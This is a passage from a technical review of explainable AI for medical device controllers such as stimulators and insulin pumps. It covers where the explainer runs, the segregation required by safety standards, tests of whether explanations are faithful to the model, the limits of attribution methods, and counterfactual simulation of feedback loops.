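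*A Deployment-Oriented Framework for Explainable AI-Assisted eBPF/XDP Mitigation at the IoT Edge* (Tolay, 2026) deliberately separates explanation from mitigation. It proposes a gateway that protects connected devices, such as cameras and hospital monitors, from network attacks. A small program in the core of the operating system passes or drops each packet according to a list of rules. A slower program outside the core looks for suspicious traffic and updates the rules. If a camera starts contacting hundreds of unfamiliar addresses, the gateway can immediately limit its traffic for a short time. The gateway adds the explanation to the log and the alert afterward. It explains only suspicious events and a sample of normal ones.

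Tolay acknowledges not having built or measured this system, but proposes a useful plan for testing it. The plan is to measure the explanation's delay separately from the protective action's delay, report the 95th and 99th percentiles, and compare how the controller is affected when the explainer runs inside the loop and when it runs after the event. The plan also lists an attack that floods the explainer with events.

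Explaining events instead of cycles makes slow methods practical. At the 39.5 events an hour that Sisterson's epilepsy patients averaged, a 12-second explainer would need about eight minutes of computing per hour. Explaining every cycle of a 10 Hz device would need five days. But events cluster. Twenty events within a minute would keep the explainer busy for about four and a half minutes, so it needs a queue of limited length and a rule for which events to drop. Dropped events can be explained later, during replay.

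An explainer that runs only occasionally also takes longer than the published timings. Dehghani and colleagues, for example, ran two untimed rounds before each measurement, which loads the program and its data into fast memory. A device that explains one event every few minutes would often have to load them while producing the explanation.

In Tolay's proposed gateway design, the explanation can lead the gateway to narrow, extend or cancel the action. This would be wrong for a medical device such as a stimulator, because it would make the explainer part of the controller. A clinician may use the explanation to decide whether to change the settings, but nothing should automatically change the treatment based on it.

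### Battery and radio

A 60 ms explanation takes about the same energy whether it runs inside the control task or in the background, so priorities and queues don't save energy. If it runs in every cycle alongside a 12 ms controller, the chip does six times as much work as it would running the controller alone.

How much the explainer's energy use matters depends on the chip. Suppose an implant could set aside one watt-hour of its battery for computing, a figure invented for this example. That would run the eight decision trees of Zhu and colleagues, at a simulated 2.8 microwatts, for about 40 years. It would run one of the two neural-network chips in their review for 167 days at 249 microwatts, and the other for 13 hours at 77 milliwatts. An explainer that did five times the controller's work in every cycle would cut the 167 days to 28. If it explained only 39.5 events an hour on a 10 Hz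 device, it would add about half a percent to the computing. The 12-second explainer would more than double the computing even at that rate.

These figures give only a sense of scale, because stimulation and radio draw on the same battery. Still, they show that we can learn little about implants from the Jetson results. A board that draws 20 watts uses about seven million times as much power as the eight trees, and it would produce too much heat for the surrounding tissue to carry away if it were implanted in a patient's chest. GPU partitioning is relevant to bedside machines such as ventilators.

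A second processor avoids sharing computing time with the controller, but it draws power even when idle. If explanations are rare, this can use more energy than the explanations themselves, so the developer can let the processor sleep between events. The second processor can read from the decision recorder's buffer but should not be able to write to the controller's memory. The main remaining connection is the shared battery. If the second processor draws a surge of current when it wakes, the voltage can drop far enough to restart the controller. A tester should therefore start the explainer at full load with the battery almost empty, and also short-circuit or freeze the second processor to check that treatment continues.

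Outside the body, computing power is plentiful, and the main concern becomes the energy the implant's radio uses to send data. Suppose, with invented figures, that the implant's processor draws 10 milliwatts while it explains and the radio uses a millionth of a joule per bit. A 60 ms explanation inside the implant then takes 0.6 millijoules, and sending the 56-byte record of one decision takes about 0.45, so the two use similar amounts of energy. The 12-second explainer would take 120 millijoules inside the implant, far more than sending the record. If the implant already sends its records for later replay, explaining them elsewhere takes no extra energy from the implant. Streaming the raw signal takes much more energy, which is why the epilepsy patients had to recharge every day.

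The three outside machines differ mainly in when they can produce an explanation. The programmer is available only at a clinic visit or during a remote session. A phone can start as soon as a record arrives, if the patient carries it, keeps it charged, and hasn't installed an update that shuts down background apps. A cloud server can run the slowest methods for thousands of patients, but it depends on every earlier link in the chain. Zou and colleagues warn that the unpredictable timing of servers shared through virtualisation can easily undermine a real-time guarantee. This is tolerable when no patient's treatment waits for the explainer, but it would be a serious flaw if the device ever paused for an explanation.

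An implant with a learned controller should usually record data and leave the explaining to an outside device, except for explanations that take only a few operations, such as the terms of a linear detector. A bedside or wearable device with power to spare can reasonably run an explainer in the background. An explanation should run in the control task only if it is so short that the developer can include it in the trial and give it no further attention.

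### Segregation in the safety standards

Where the explainer runs also affects how much work it takes to document. IEC 62304 grades medical device software by the harm that its failure could contribute to. Class A means no injury, class B an injury that isn't serious, and class C serious injury or death. Every part of a class C system is also class C unless the manufacturer justifies a lower class and explains how that part is segregated. For class C software, the manufacturer must also identify the segregation that risk control depends on and state how it will remain effective. The standard's example of segregation is running software on different processors that share no resources.

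An explainer inside the control task has no such segregation, so it needs the same development process as the controller. That is a heavy burden for an explanation library developed at a university. IEC 62304 classes such code as software of unknown provenance, and a manufacturer that includes it must specify its requirements and review its known faults. On a phone, the same library can't stop the stimulation, so a lower safety class is much easier to defend. It may still not be class A, because a false explanation can lead a clinician to choose harmful settings.

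ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, has a related requirement called freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one part must not cause another to violate a safety requirement. The standard doesn't apply to medical devices, but its three categories of interference make a practical checklist for an explainer: timing and execution, memory, and exchange of information. An explainer stuck in a loop interferes through timing, and the usual defence is a fixed time budget enforced by a hardware timer. One that overwrites the controller's internal state interferes through memory, which the processor can prevent by restricting where each program may write. One that sends the controller a malformed message interferes through the exchange of information, and the simplest defence is to give it no way to send the controller messages.

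Freedom from interference is weaker than non-interference because it rules out only effects that break a safety requirement. If the requirement is a response within 100 ms, an explainer that slows every response from 12 ms to 37 ms still satisfies it. So does one that changes the last digit of the output, as long as the result stays within the safe range. A manufacturer can therefore have a sound segregation argument under either standard even though the device no longer behaves as it did in its trial. The manufacturer can detect the change only by comparing recorded outputs and timing.

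## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

A developer also has to test whether the explanations are faithful to the deployed model, because an explainer that printed random numbers on a separate chip would pass every test of segregation and non-interference. The device would still treat the patient as it did in the trial, but the explanations would be worthless. Faithfulness is harder to test than timing because nobody has a list of correct explanations for a neural network. Researchers instead check whether an explanation does something a true one should, such as predict how the output changes when someone alters the input.

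The tests require running the model many times, so they should be done in replay, on a copy whose outputs match the recorded ones. Several of the tests give good scores to explainers that are obviously false, and one gives an excellent score to random numbers.

### Deleting and inserting samples

In a deletion test, the tester removes parts of the input, starting with the supposedly most important, and records how quickly the output falls. In a simplified, invented example, a network reads five samples with the values 1, 2, 5, 4 and 1, and its output is a tenth of the sum of the third and fourth. The output is 0.9, and a correct attribution gives 0.5 to the third sample, 0.4 to the fourth and zero to the others. The tester sets the samples to zero one by one, from highest attribution to lowest, and runs the model after each step.

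| Samples set to zero | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, correct ranking | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, reversed ranking | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Output, average of random rankings | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |

The score is the area under the curve, with the signal's full length scaled to 1. A lower score is better: the correct ranking scores 0.17, random rankings score 0.45 and the reversed ranking scores 0.73. An insertion test starts with all samples set to zero and restores the most important ones first. A higher score is better in this test, and the correct ranking scores 0.73.

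Both tests need more than one signal, because a random ranking starts with the third and fourth samples, in that order, once in 20 tries on average. The random-number explainer will therefore sometimes get a perfect score. Both tests also depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size. An explainer that gave the third sample 0.9 and the fourth 0.001 would produce the same curves as the correct one.

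### Infidelity and sensitivity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that does take size into account. It compares the change in output that the explanation predicts with the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\Phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

$I$ is the amount subtracted from each input, and $\Phi(x)$ is the explanation, written as an effect per unit of input. In the five-sample example, the correct effect is 0.1 per unit for the third and fourth samples. Setting the third sample to zero subtracts 5, so the explanation predicts that the output will fall by 0.5. The output does fall by 0.5, so the error is zero. Halving every value in the explanation leaves the deletion curve unchanged, but the predicted fall is then 0.25, which gives a squared error of 0.0625.

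The result depends on which changes the tester tries, because Yeh and colleagues prove that different choices of $I$ make different explainers optimal. If $I$ is a tiny change to one input, the gradient is optimal. If $I$ sets one input at a time to zero, the optimal explainer is the one that computes its attributions the same way. If $I$ removes random sets of inputs with the weights that KernelSHAP uses, Shapley values are optimal. A developer who chooses the changes after choosing the explainer can therefore guarantee a good score. It is safer to decide first which changes matter clinically, such as beta power returning to its calm level.

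Their second measure, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \|\Phi(y) - \Phi(x)\|$$

The sensitivity measure detects explainers whose output changes sharply between nearly identical readings. But Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer that prints the same numbers for every reading scores zero, the best possible result, so the measure is useful only alongside infidelity. They also found that moderately smoothing an explanation usually improves both scores. But near a switch in the controller's logic, a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly, so low sensitivity there suggests that the explanation is unfaithful.

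### Randomising the model

An explanation that describes a model should change when the model does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this into a test. The tester copies the network, replaces the weights in its last layer with random numbers, and explains the same inputs again. The tester then randomises the next layer down and continues until no trained weights remain. If the explanations hardly change, they can't describe what the network learned. In a second version, the tester trains another copy on shuffled labels and compares its explanations with the original's.

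On image classifiers, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided backpropagation, which follows the gradient but discards its negative values, failed because its pictures stayed the same even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. Because both methods multiply by the input, their pictures still showed the outline of a bird after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched. Comparing only absolute values would miss that change. In a stimulator, the sign shows whether an input raised or lowered the current, so the comparison should keep the signs.

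The random-number explainer does very well on this test because its numbers after randomisation are unrelated to those before. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) prove that unrelated noise gets close to the best possible score on the usual similarity measure. They also show that a faithful explanation should keep some resemblance to the one from before randomisation. If the lower layers ignore an input, randomising the layers above them can't restore its influence, so its attribution should stay near zero. In their experiments, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation scored poorly on the randomisation test but clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients at predicting the effect of blurring parts of an image.

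The training task also affects the test result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. On this task, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed. Weight randomisation is therefore a low-compute way to find explainers that need investigating, but it can't rank the others.

### Planting features with a known role

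A developer can also create a test case where the correct explanation is known. They insert a pulse into background noise, make the label depend on the pulse, train a network on these signals and check whether the explainer picks out the pulse. For a stricter test, they train two networks on the same signals, one to detect the pulse and one to detect something else, and check whether the explanations differ accordingly.

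Menadjiev and colleagues gave a network three extra inputs alongside such a signal: a shortcut that revealed the class, an informative value and a distractor. Their explainer, GRAIL, ranked them in the right order, with average attributions of 0.50 for the shortcut, 0.39 for the informative value and 0.06 for the distractor, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But positive and negative attributions cancel in an average. If we ignore the signs, the distractor's average is 0.25, half the shortcut's, so explanations of single decisions often gave the distractor noticeable weight. Either the network had learned to use the distractor a little, or the explainer was wrong. The test can't show which, because planting a feature controls only the data, not how the network uses them.

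These tests also use new networks trained for the purpose. For a validated device, the developer can add an artificial burst of beta activity to a recording, confirm that the deployed model's output changes, and check whether the explanation attributes the change to the burst.

Every test fails to detect some errors, so it helps to run deliberately false explainers through all of the tests. If a false explainer scores as well as the real one on a test, that test provides no evidence that the real one is faithful.

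| Test | Fresh random numbers | The same numbers every time | The signal itself, printed as its own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion and insertion | Poor on average | Good only if the important samples are always in the same place | Good if the model relies on the largest samples |
| Infidelity | Poor | Usually poor | Usually poor, because the sizes are wrong |
| Max-sensitivity | Poor | Perfect | Very good |
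| Weight randomisation | Very good | Fails | Fails |
| Planted features | Poor on average | Good only if the feature is always in the same place | Good if the feature stands out from the background |

The column for constant numbers matters in medicine. Menadjiev and colleagues aligned the heartbeats in one of their data sets on the tallest spike, so an explainer that always marked that position would find the spike in every beat without using the classifier.

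### Why physiological signals are hard to test

Most of these tests require removing part of the input, and a stretch of brain signal has no natural "off" value. Neighbouring samples also resemble each other. At 250 samples a second, one cycle of a 20 Hz rhythm covers 12.5 samples. Setting one of them to zero may hardly affect the output because the rest still carry the rhythm, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the sample's attribution was too high. Removing longer stretches avoids this error.

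Zeros can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. A flat stretch within an oscillation has a sharp edge at each end, and a network that responds to steep changes may react to those edges. A network trained on NeuroPace RNS recordings, which go flat during stimulation, could treat inserted zeros as stimulation, so its output would reflect a false event instead of missing information.

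GRAIL avoids both problems by generating a realistic replacement. Menadjiev and colleagues explain that it first summarises each named part, or region, of the signal with a few numbers, such as its level, trend and peak. To remove a region, it draws new values for those numbers from reference signals, normal ones by default. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of curves, then generates a stretch of signal that has those values and joins the signal on either side. GRAIL runs the classifier on many such versions and averages the changes in its output into Owen values, a form of Shapley value that keeps the features of each region together.

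The researchers compared GRAIL with twelve other methods, including KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, on six data sets with 20 to 100 signals each. All the methods explained the same kind of network, a time-series classifier called InceptionTime. For each method, the researchers computed the same faithfulness correlation as for GRAIL's fast versions, once with regenerated regions and once with a neutral filler spliced in.

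| Data | GRAIL, regenerated | Best other method, regenerated | GRAIL, filler | Best other method, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | -0.114 | -0.184 | 0.568 |
| Synthetic signals with extra inputs | 0.921 | 0.646 | 0.219 | 0.385 |
| Heartbeats | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensors | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |
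| Semiconductor sensors | 0.542 | 0.113 | -0.079 | 0.335 |

GRAIL beats all twelve other methods on every data set when the test regenerates the missing region, but loses to at least one of them on every data set when the test uses filler. On the first synthetic set, integrated gradients scored -0.288 with regeneration, which is worse than chance, and 0.568 with filler, the best score in the group. Its explanations were the same in both tests, so the difference came only from the removal method.

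The paper argues that filler favours methods that use filler. That is fair, but the regenerated test favours GRAIL for the same reason, because the explainer and the test use the same generator. The paper's summary also states that GRAIL still performs best on real data with filler, but its own table shows that eight of the twelve methods scored higher than GRAIL on heartbeats.

Regeneration is still the better default for raw physiological signals, because the model then runs on inputs similar to those it was trained on. But it relies on a second model, the generator, which can be wrong. Menadjiev and colleagues checked how well the generator's uncertainty estimates matched real signals, and found a gap of 0.23 to 0.40 on a scale where 0 is perfect. They also tried five ways of choosing the reference signals, and the scores on heartbeats stayed between 0.669 and 0.696. Because "different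 from a normal beat" and "different from the average beat" are different explanations with similar scores, a developer can't choose the reference based on a good score.

A tester should report results for both kinds of removal and regenerate regions with a different generator from the explainer's. For a controller that reads band powers, the tester needs no generator, because replacement values can come from recorded readings. The tester can copy neighbouring bands together so that a brain has actually produced that combination.

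### How much explanation methods disagree

If the tests can't settle which method is right, comparing the methods with each other may not settle it either. Recent studies of medical signals found anything from near-perfect agreement between methods to opposite rankings, though none of the models studied controlled a device.

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) studied networks that detect depression from an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of brain activity from the scalp. Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and a method that shuffles inputs ranked the features in nearly the same order, with Kendall correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Any two of these methods agreed on which feature mattered more in roughly 93% to 97% of feature pairs. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, gave a noticeably different ranking.

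Two explanation methods can agree about a model overall but disagree about individual decisions. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) applied two gradient-based methods to a network that finds brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The methods agreed strongly on which sensor channels mattered most overall, but agreement between their individual attributions was relatively low for the pulse channel, even though it was one of the important channels. This matters because people who ask why a device changed a treatment need an explanation of that one decision.

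*EEG-Xplain* (2026) compared the rankings with how far the model's confidence fell when part of the signal was missing. For a network called EEGMamba, SHAP had a perfect correlation of 1.0, while LIME, which fits a simple local model around each reading, had -0.3. For another network, BIOT, LIME had 0.77 and SHAP 0.03. A developer who picked SHAP because of its result on EEGMamba would have chosen badly for BIOT. These figures are weak evidence, however. The EEGMamba ranking had only five items, and a random ranking of five items is perfect once in 120 tries, so the paper overstates the result by marking it as significant at the 0.1% level.

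Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either, because two gradient-based methods can share the same error, for instance when the output has levelled off. Disagreement is more informative because someone has to look for the reason, which may be as simple as two different baselines. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, warns against resolving a disagreement by choosing the explanation that fits clinical intuition. It recommends looking at quantitative validation data and raising the discrepancy with the vendor. A manufacturer can prevent some of this trouble by settling on the method and baseline before release, so that nobody chooses the explanation they prefer after each incident.

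### What attributions cannot show

Some questions are beyond whole families of attribution methods, however carefully a developer implements them. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output at the baseline:

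$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of functions of one input each, it gives each input the same attribution it would give if that input's function were the whole model.

The theorem concerns questions about how the output would respond if one input moved within some range around its present value. For example, would slightly lower beta power have reduced the current, or does the output depend on wrist movement at all? Suppose a user wants to decide between two answers, "higher beta raises the output" and "higher beta lowers it", using nothing but the attribution. Call the guaranteed chance of recognising the first answer when it is true the specificity, and the same chance for the second the sensitivity. The theorem states that

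$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the reading with almost any behaviour elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are rich enough, but linear models are not.

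An invented network with one input shows how this happens. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as beta power goes from 0 to 2, then falls to 0.9 at a beta power of 3. With a baseline of 0, any complete method must give beta an attribution of 0.9 at that point, because there is no other input to share it with. The attribution is positive, yet raising beta a little further lowers the output. The 0.9 correctly describes the difference from the baseline, but a clinician would be wrong to read it as meaning that more beta produces more current at that point.

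The theorem is about guarantees over all models in a class, so it doesn't show that SHAP is misleading for any particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these experiments. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

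Several options remain. The gradient answers questions about sufficiently small changes, at least for a model that has a usable gradient. For a linear detector, all the usual methods give the right answer. For everything else, the tester can change the input and run the model. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of input, then $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$ detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

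$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

and they never report an effect that isn't there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. Changing many inputs together is far more expensive, and Bilodeau and colleagues put the cost for ten inputs at roughly 20,000 runs. An analyst with a replay of an eight-input controller can test each input separately in 40 runs. The changes are small enough that the inputs stay realistic, and the result is a direct answer to the clinician's question.

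### Errors that real-time use adds

An explainer that passes these tests in the laboratory can still give false explanations on a device, because it may have to stop early, deliver its results late or describe a model that has since changed.

To measure the effect of stopping early, the developer replays recorded cycles with a slow reference method and compares the two sets of attributions. A simple error for cycle $t$ is

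$$e_t = \frac{\sum_i |\hat{\phi}_{t,i} - \phi^{*}_{t,i}|}{\sum_i |\phi^{*}_{t,i}|},$$

where $\hat{\phi}$ comes from the device and $\phi^{*}$ from the reference. Both have to use the same baseline and removal method, otherwise the error includes a difference of definition. Running the reference twice shows how much random error it has of its own. If all the reference attributions are close to zero, the ratio becomes meaningless, and the developer should report the plain difference instead.

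As with a surrogate tree, the average error can be low even when explanations of rare decisions are bad. If the error is 60% in the 2% of cycles that raise the current and 5% in the rest, the average is only 6.1%. The developer should report the median and the 95th percentile separately for routine cycles, rare cycles and those with a high risk to the patient, and give the number of cycles in each group. For a stimulator, the high-risk group would include large rises in current and readings near a threshold. For an insulin pump, it would include doses given while glucose was low or falling.

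Errors in size and errors in ranking also need separate figures. GRAIL's test with 128 orders had 14% sampling noise, but its ranking still had a correlation of 0.98 with that of the longest run. If the noise varied with the inverse square root of the number of orders, as is usual, an explainer with time for only nine orders would have about 53% noise, and one that stopped after three would have 91%. Such an explanation might still identify the main input, but its numbers would be too unreliable to display.

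A late explanation can be accurate for the cycle it describes but no longer apply when it arrives. The 12-second explainer that shares a chip with a 10 Hz stimulator finishes about 137 cycles after the decision, and the current may have risen and fallen several times by then. In an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle, the same explanation usually arrives before the next dose. The developer can measure the effect in replay by comparing the reference attributions for the explained cycle with those for the cycle in which the explanation arrived. Useful figures are the median and 99th-percentile age of an explanation on arrival, and the share of explanations for which the treatment or the most important input had changed by then. The screen should show the time of the decision and the treatment given then, and never present an old explanation as the current one.

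A slow explainer can also mix up cycles, for example by combining the reading from one with the internal state from a later one. It then explains a decision that the device never made. A tester can expose this error by inserting a beta burst into a single cycle of a recording and checking that the explanation with that cycle's number is the one that identifies the burst as a factor.

Model updates are mostly a problem for explainers prepared in advance, such as amortised networks, surrogate trees and stored explanations. If an update changed the calculation from $2x_1$ to $x_1 + x_2$, an amortised explainer trained on the old model would still give the first input all the credit. Checking the sum of the attributions can't reveal this error, because the FastSHAP correction makes the sum match the new model's output.

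Menadjiev and colleagues note that the weight randomisation test requires retraining their fast explainer, because they train it on a single model. The explainer also needs retraining after every model update. Each explainer should therefore carry the hash of the model it was prepared for, and the software should withhold explanations if the hash doesn't match the deployed model. After retraining, the developer repeats the comparison with the slow reference on a fixed set of recordings and publishes the old and new versions' errors for each type of cycle. If the update changed the thresholds, the set also needs new readings near them.

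### Faithful explanations of wrong decisions

Suppose a stimulator's network treats electrical interference as beta activity and raises the current. An explanation that attributes most of the increase to the beta input is faithful to the calculation, even though the decision is wrong. An unfaithful explanation can also accompany a correct decision and look sensible. The radiology review uses "plausibility" to mean how well an explanation fits clinical expectations, and describes plausible but unfaithful explanations as the more worrying kind because nobody can recognise them by looking.

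A faithful explanation that looks wrong can reveal a fault in the model. The same review describes networks that detect a collapsed lung by finding the chest drain used to treat it. An explanation that highlights the drain exposes this problem, which the network's accuracy figures don't show. Menadjiev and colleagues also found an unexpected result when they explained a network that detects a thickened heart muscle from heartbeats, age and sex. Age was the most important input in 62.5% of cases, ahead of the spike that cardiologists would expect. Setting only the age to a typical value changed the output by about as much as age's attribution implied, which supports the explanation. Cardiologists would still need to judge whether the network should rely so heavily on age.

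Confusing faithfulness with correctness can affect treatment. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, report that explanations of individual predictions increased clinicians' trust and diagnostic accuracy in a pilot study, but also raised concern about relying too much on the AI. Comparing the explanation with the deployed model tests faithfulness, but only data on patient outcomes can show whether the decisions were right. A manufacturer should therefore document the two kinds of evidence separately.

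## Explaining a feedback loop instead of a single output

A faithful explanation of one dose can still mislead a patient about the treatment, because in a closed loop each dose changes the readings that lead to the next one. The methods described so far explain what the deployed model did with a reading, but not how the device's earlier doses helped produce that reading.

### A correct attribution that misses the cause

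In this invented example, an insulin pump with a five-minute cycle has a simple controller. Its background rate is 1 unit an hour. It adds 0.04 units an hour for each mg/dL of glucose above 120, and 0.4 units an hour for each mg/dL that glucose has risen since the last cycle. It subtracts the same amounts per mg/dL when glucose is below 120 or falling, and it can't deliver less than zero. The table shows every sixth cycle over two hours.

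| Time | Glucose (mg/dL) | Change since last cycle | Contribution of level | Contribution of change | Insulin (units an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 180 | +2 | +2.4 | +0.8 | 4.2 |
| 12:30 | 190 | +1 | +2.8 | +0.4 | 4.2 |
| 13:00 | 180 | -3 | +2.4 | -1.2 | 2.2 |
| 13:30 | 150 | -6 | +1.2 | -2.4 | 0 (calculated: -0.2) |
| 14:00 | 115 | -6 | -0.2 | -2.4 | 0 (calculated: -1.6) |

The attribution correctly identifies falling glucose as the main reason the pump is off at 14:00, but it doesn't show why glucose was falling. Between 12:00 and 13:00, the pump delivered about 2.7 units more than its background rate. If each unit eventually lowers this patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and half of that effect has arrived by 14:00, the extra insulin accounts for almost 70 of the 75 mg/dL that glucose has fallen since 12:30. The pump switched off in response to its own earlier doses. The other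 half of their effect is still to come, so a patient who reads the explanation and assumes the pump has dealt with the problem may still develop dangerously low glucose.

Real insulin is about this slow. According to Al-Dhaleai and colleagues, the fast-acting kinds used in pumps start to work after 10 to 15 minutes and peak after one to two hours. The peak effect therefore comes 12 to 24 cycles after the dose, so an explanation of a single cycle can't cover both.

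*Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) found the same pattern in simulated patients who got a mealtime dose only if their glucose was above a threshold. Raising the threshold slightly had a negligible effect on the next reading but a cumulative effect in the long run, which someone looking only at the next reading would have missed.

### Credit over time

Some experimental insulin controllers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. For a pump, the reward might be a point for every cycle in the target glucose range. The program maximises the expected return from its current state $s$,

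$$v^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, S_t = s\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy (the rule for choosing actions), $R$ is the reward and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The discount matters a great deal for insulin. With five-minute cycles and $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two hours later counts for only 8% of an immediate one, so an explanation based on this return would almost ignore the time when the dose works hardest. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for 79%.

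Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an action and explaining its outcome. In their example, a car turns right at a junction because a road sign points right, but the left-hand route is equally long. The sign explains the turn and contributes nothing to the distance travelled. Similarly, a small rise in glucose might explain why a pump gave a dose ten minutes early, although the patient's evening would have been the same either way. (They also explain predictions of the outcome, where the inputs affect only the forecast.)

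One method explains an outcome by hiding some of the controller's inputs at one moment. At that moment, the controller takes its average action across situations where the remaining inputs have the same values, and afterwards it behaves normally. The method compares the expected returns for every set of hidden inputs and uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the inputs.

Averaging over situations that occur avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it can give credit to an input that the controller ignores. Beechey and colleagues note that if a function uses only $x_1$, a correlated input $x_2$ can still get a non-zero value. This is a particular risk in a closed loop because the controller creates such correlations. High glucose leads to large doses, so recent doses and recent glucose are correlated even if the controller reads only one of them.

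The calculation is also slow. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, present FastSVERL, which trains networks to estimate these values in one pass, much as FastSHAP does for single outputs. They tested it on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with eight inputs and 53 states, small enough to compute the exact values, and the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Training also converged on versions with up to 36 inputs, but they had no exact values to check those estimates against.

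One of their two ways of learning about outcomes is to let the controller act with some inputs hidden and record what happens. With a pump, this would mean giving a patient doses based on incomplete information, which would be unacceptable, so a developer could do it only in a simulator. The other way is to reuse old recordings, which works only if they contain enough of the situations that a controller with hidden inputs would get into.

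Another group of methods traces a controller's behaviour back to its training data. *TREX* (2026) describes methods that retrain the controller without certain trajectories (sequences of states and actions) and attribute any change in behaviour to the missing ones. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long trajectory can mix several behaviours, and attributes actions to shorter segments instead. *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study, criticises an earlier method for tracing each decision to only one cluster of trajectories.

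These methods could help a developer find out why a pump learned to underdose after breakfast. But retraining changes a controller even when the data stay the same, so the developer also needs to retrain several controllers on the full data to see how much of the change is due to chance. The methods don't help a patient who asks about this afternoon's low glucose, because that question is about an earlier dose.

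### What would have happened without the dose

To show that the lunchtime doses caused the fall at 14:00, an analyst has to compare it with an afternoon in which the pump didn't give them. That afternoon never happened, so the analyst has to simulate it:

1. Fit a model of the patient to the recorded glucose, meals and insulin.
2. Remove or change the dose in question.
3. Run the model forward from that moment.
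4. Repeat this with other patient models that fit the recording about equally well, and report the range of results.

In the third step, the analyst can either keep all later doses as recorded or have a copy of the deployed controller choose them from the simulated readings. Keeping the recorded doses measures the effect of the removed insulin on the patient. In the example, glucose would be just over 180 at 14:00. Using the controller measures what difference the decision made to the treatment. The simulated glucose would be high at 13:00, so the controller would begin the correction then, and the fall would come about an hour later instead of disappearing. The analyst should state which of these effects the explanation reports.

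ReplayBG, a tool described in *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction*, fits a blood glucose model to a patient's data and then simulates a different insulin dose or meal. *New model of glucose-insulin regulation characterizes effects of physical activity* does something similar but includes exercise. In one replay of a real day, it changed the lunch insulin dose to 50% and 150% of the original. The glucose curves separated but had almost merged again after dinner. An analyst who compared only glucose levels at the end of the day would have found practically no effect.

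The best-known simulator is UVA/Padova, from the universities of Virginia and Padua. In 2008, the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical tests of closed-loop insulin control, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. It had 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. The FDA's acceptance is good evidence that the simulator can reveal a dangerous algorithm before anyone tries it on people, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how one person's glucose would have changed on a particular afternoon.

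The version of the simulator also matters. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) reports that low-glucose events in the 2008 version didn't fully match those in clinical trials, which led to a correction in 2013. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* reports that in both versions, the same meal produced the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. The 2017 version lets insulin sensitivity vary over the day. The older versions are therefore least reliable for questions such as whether a pump caused low glucose at dawn.

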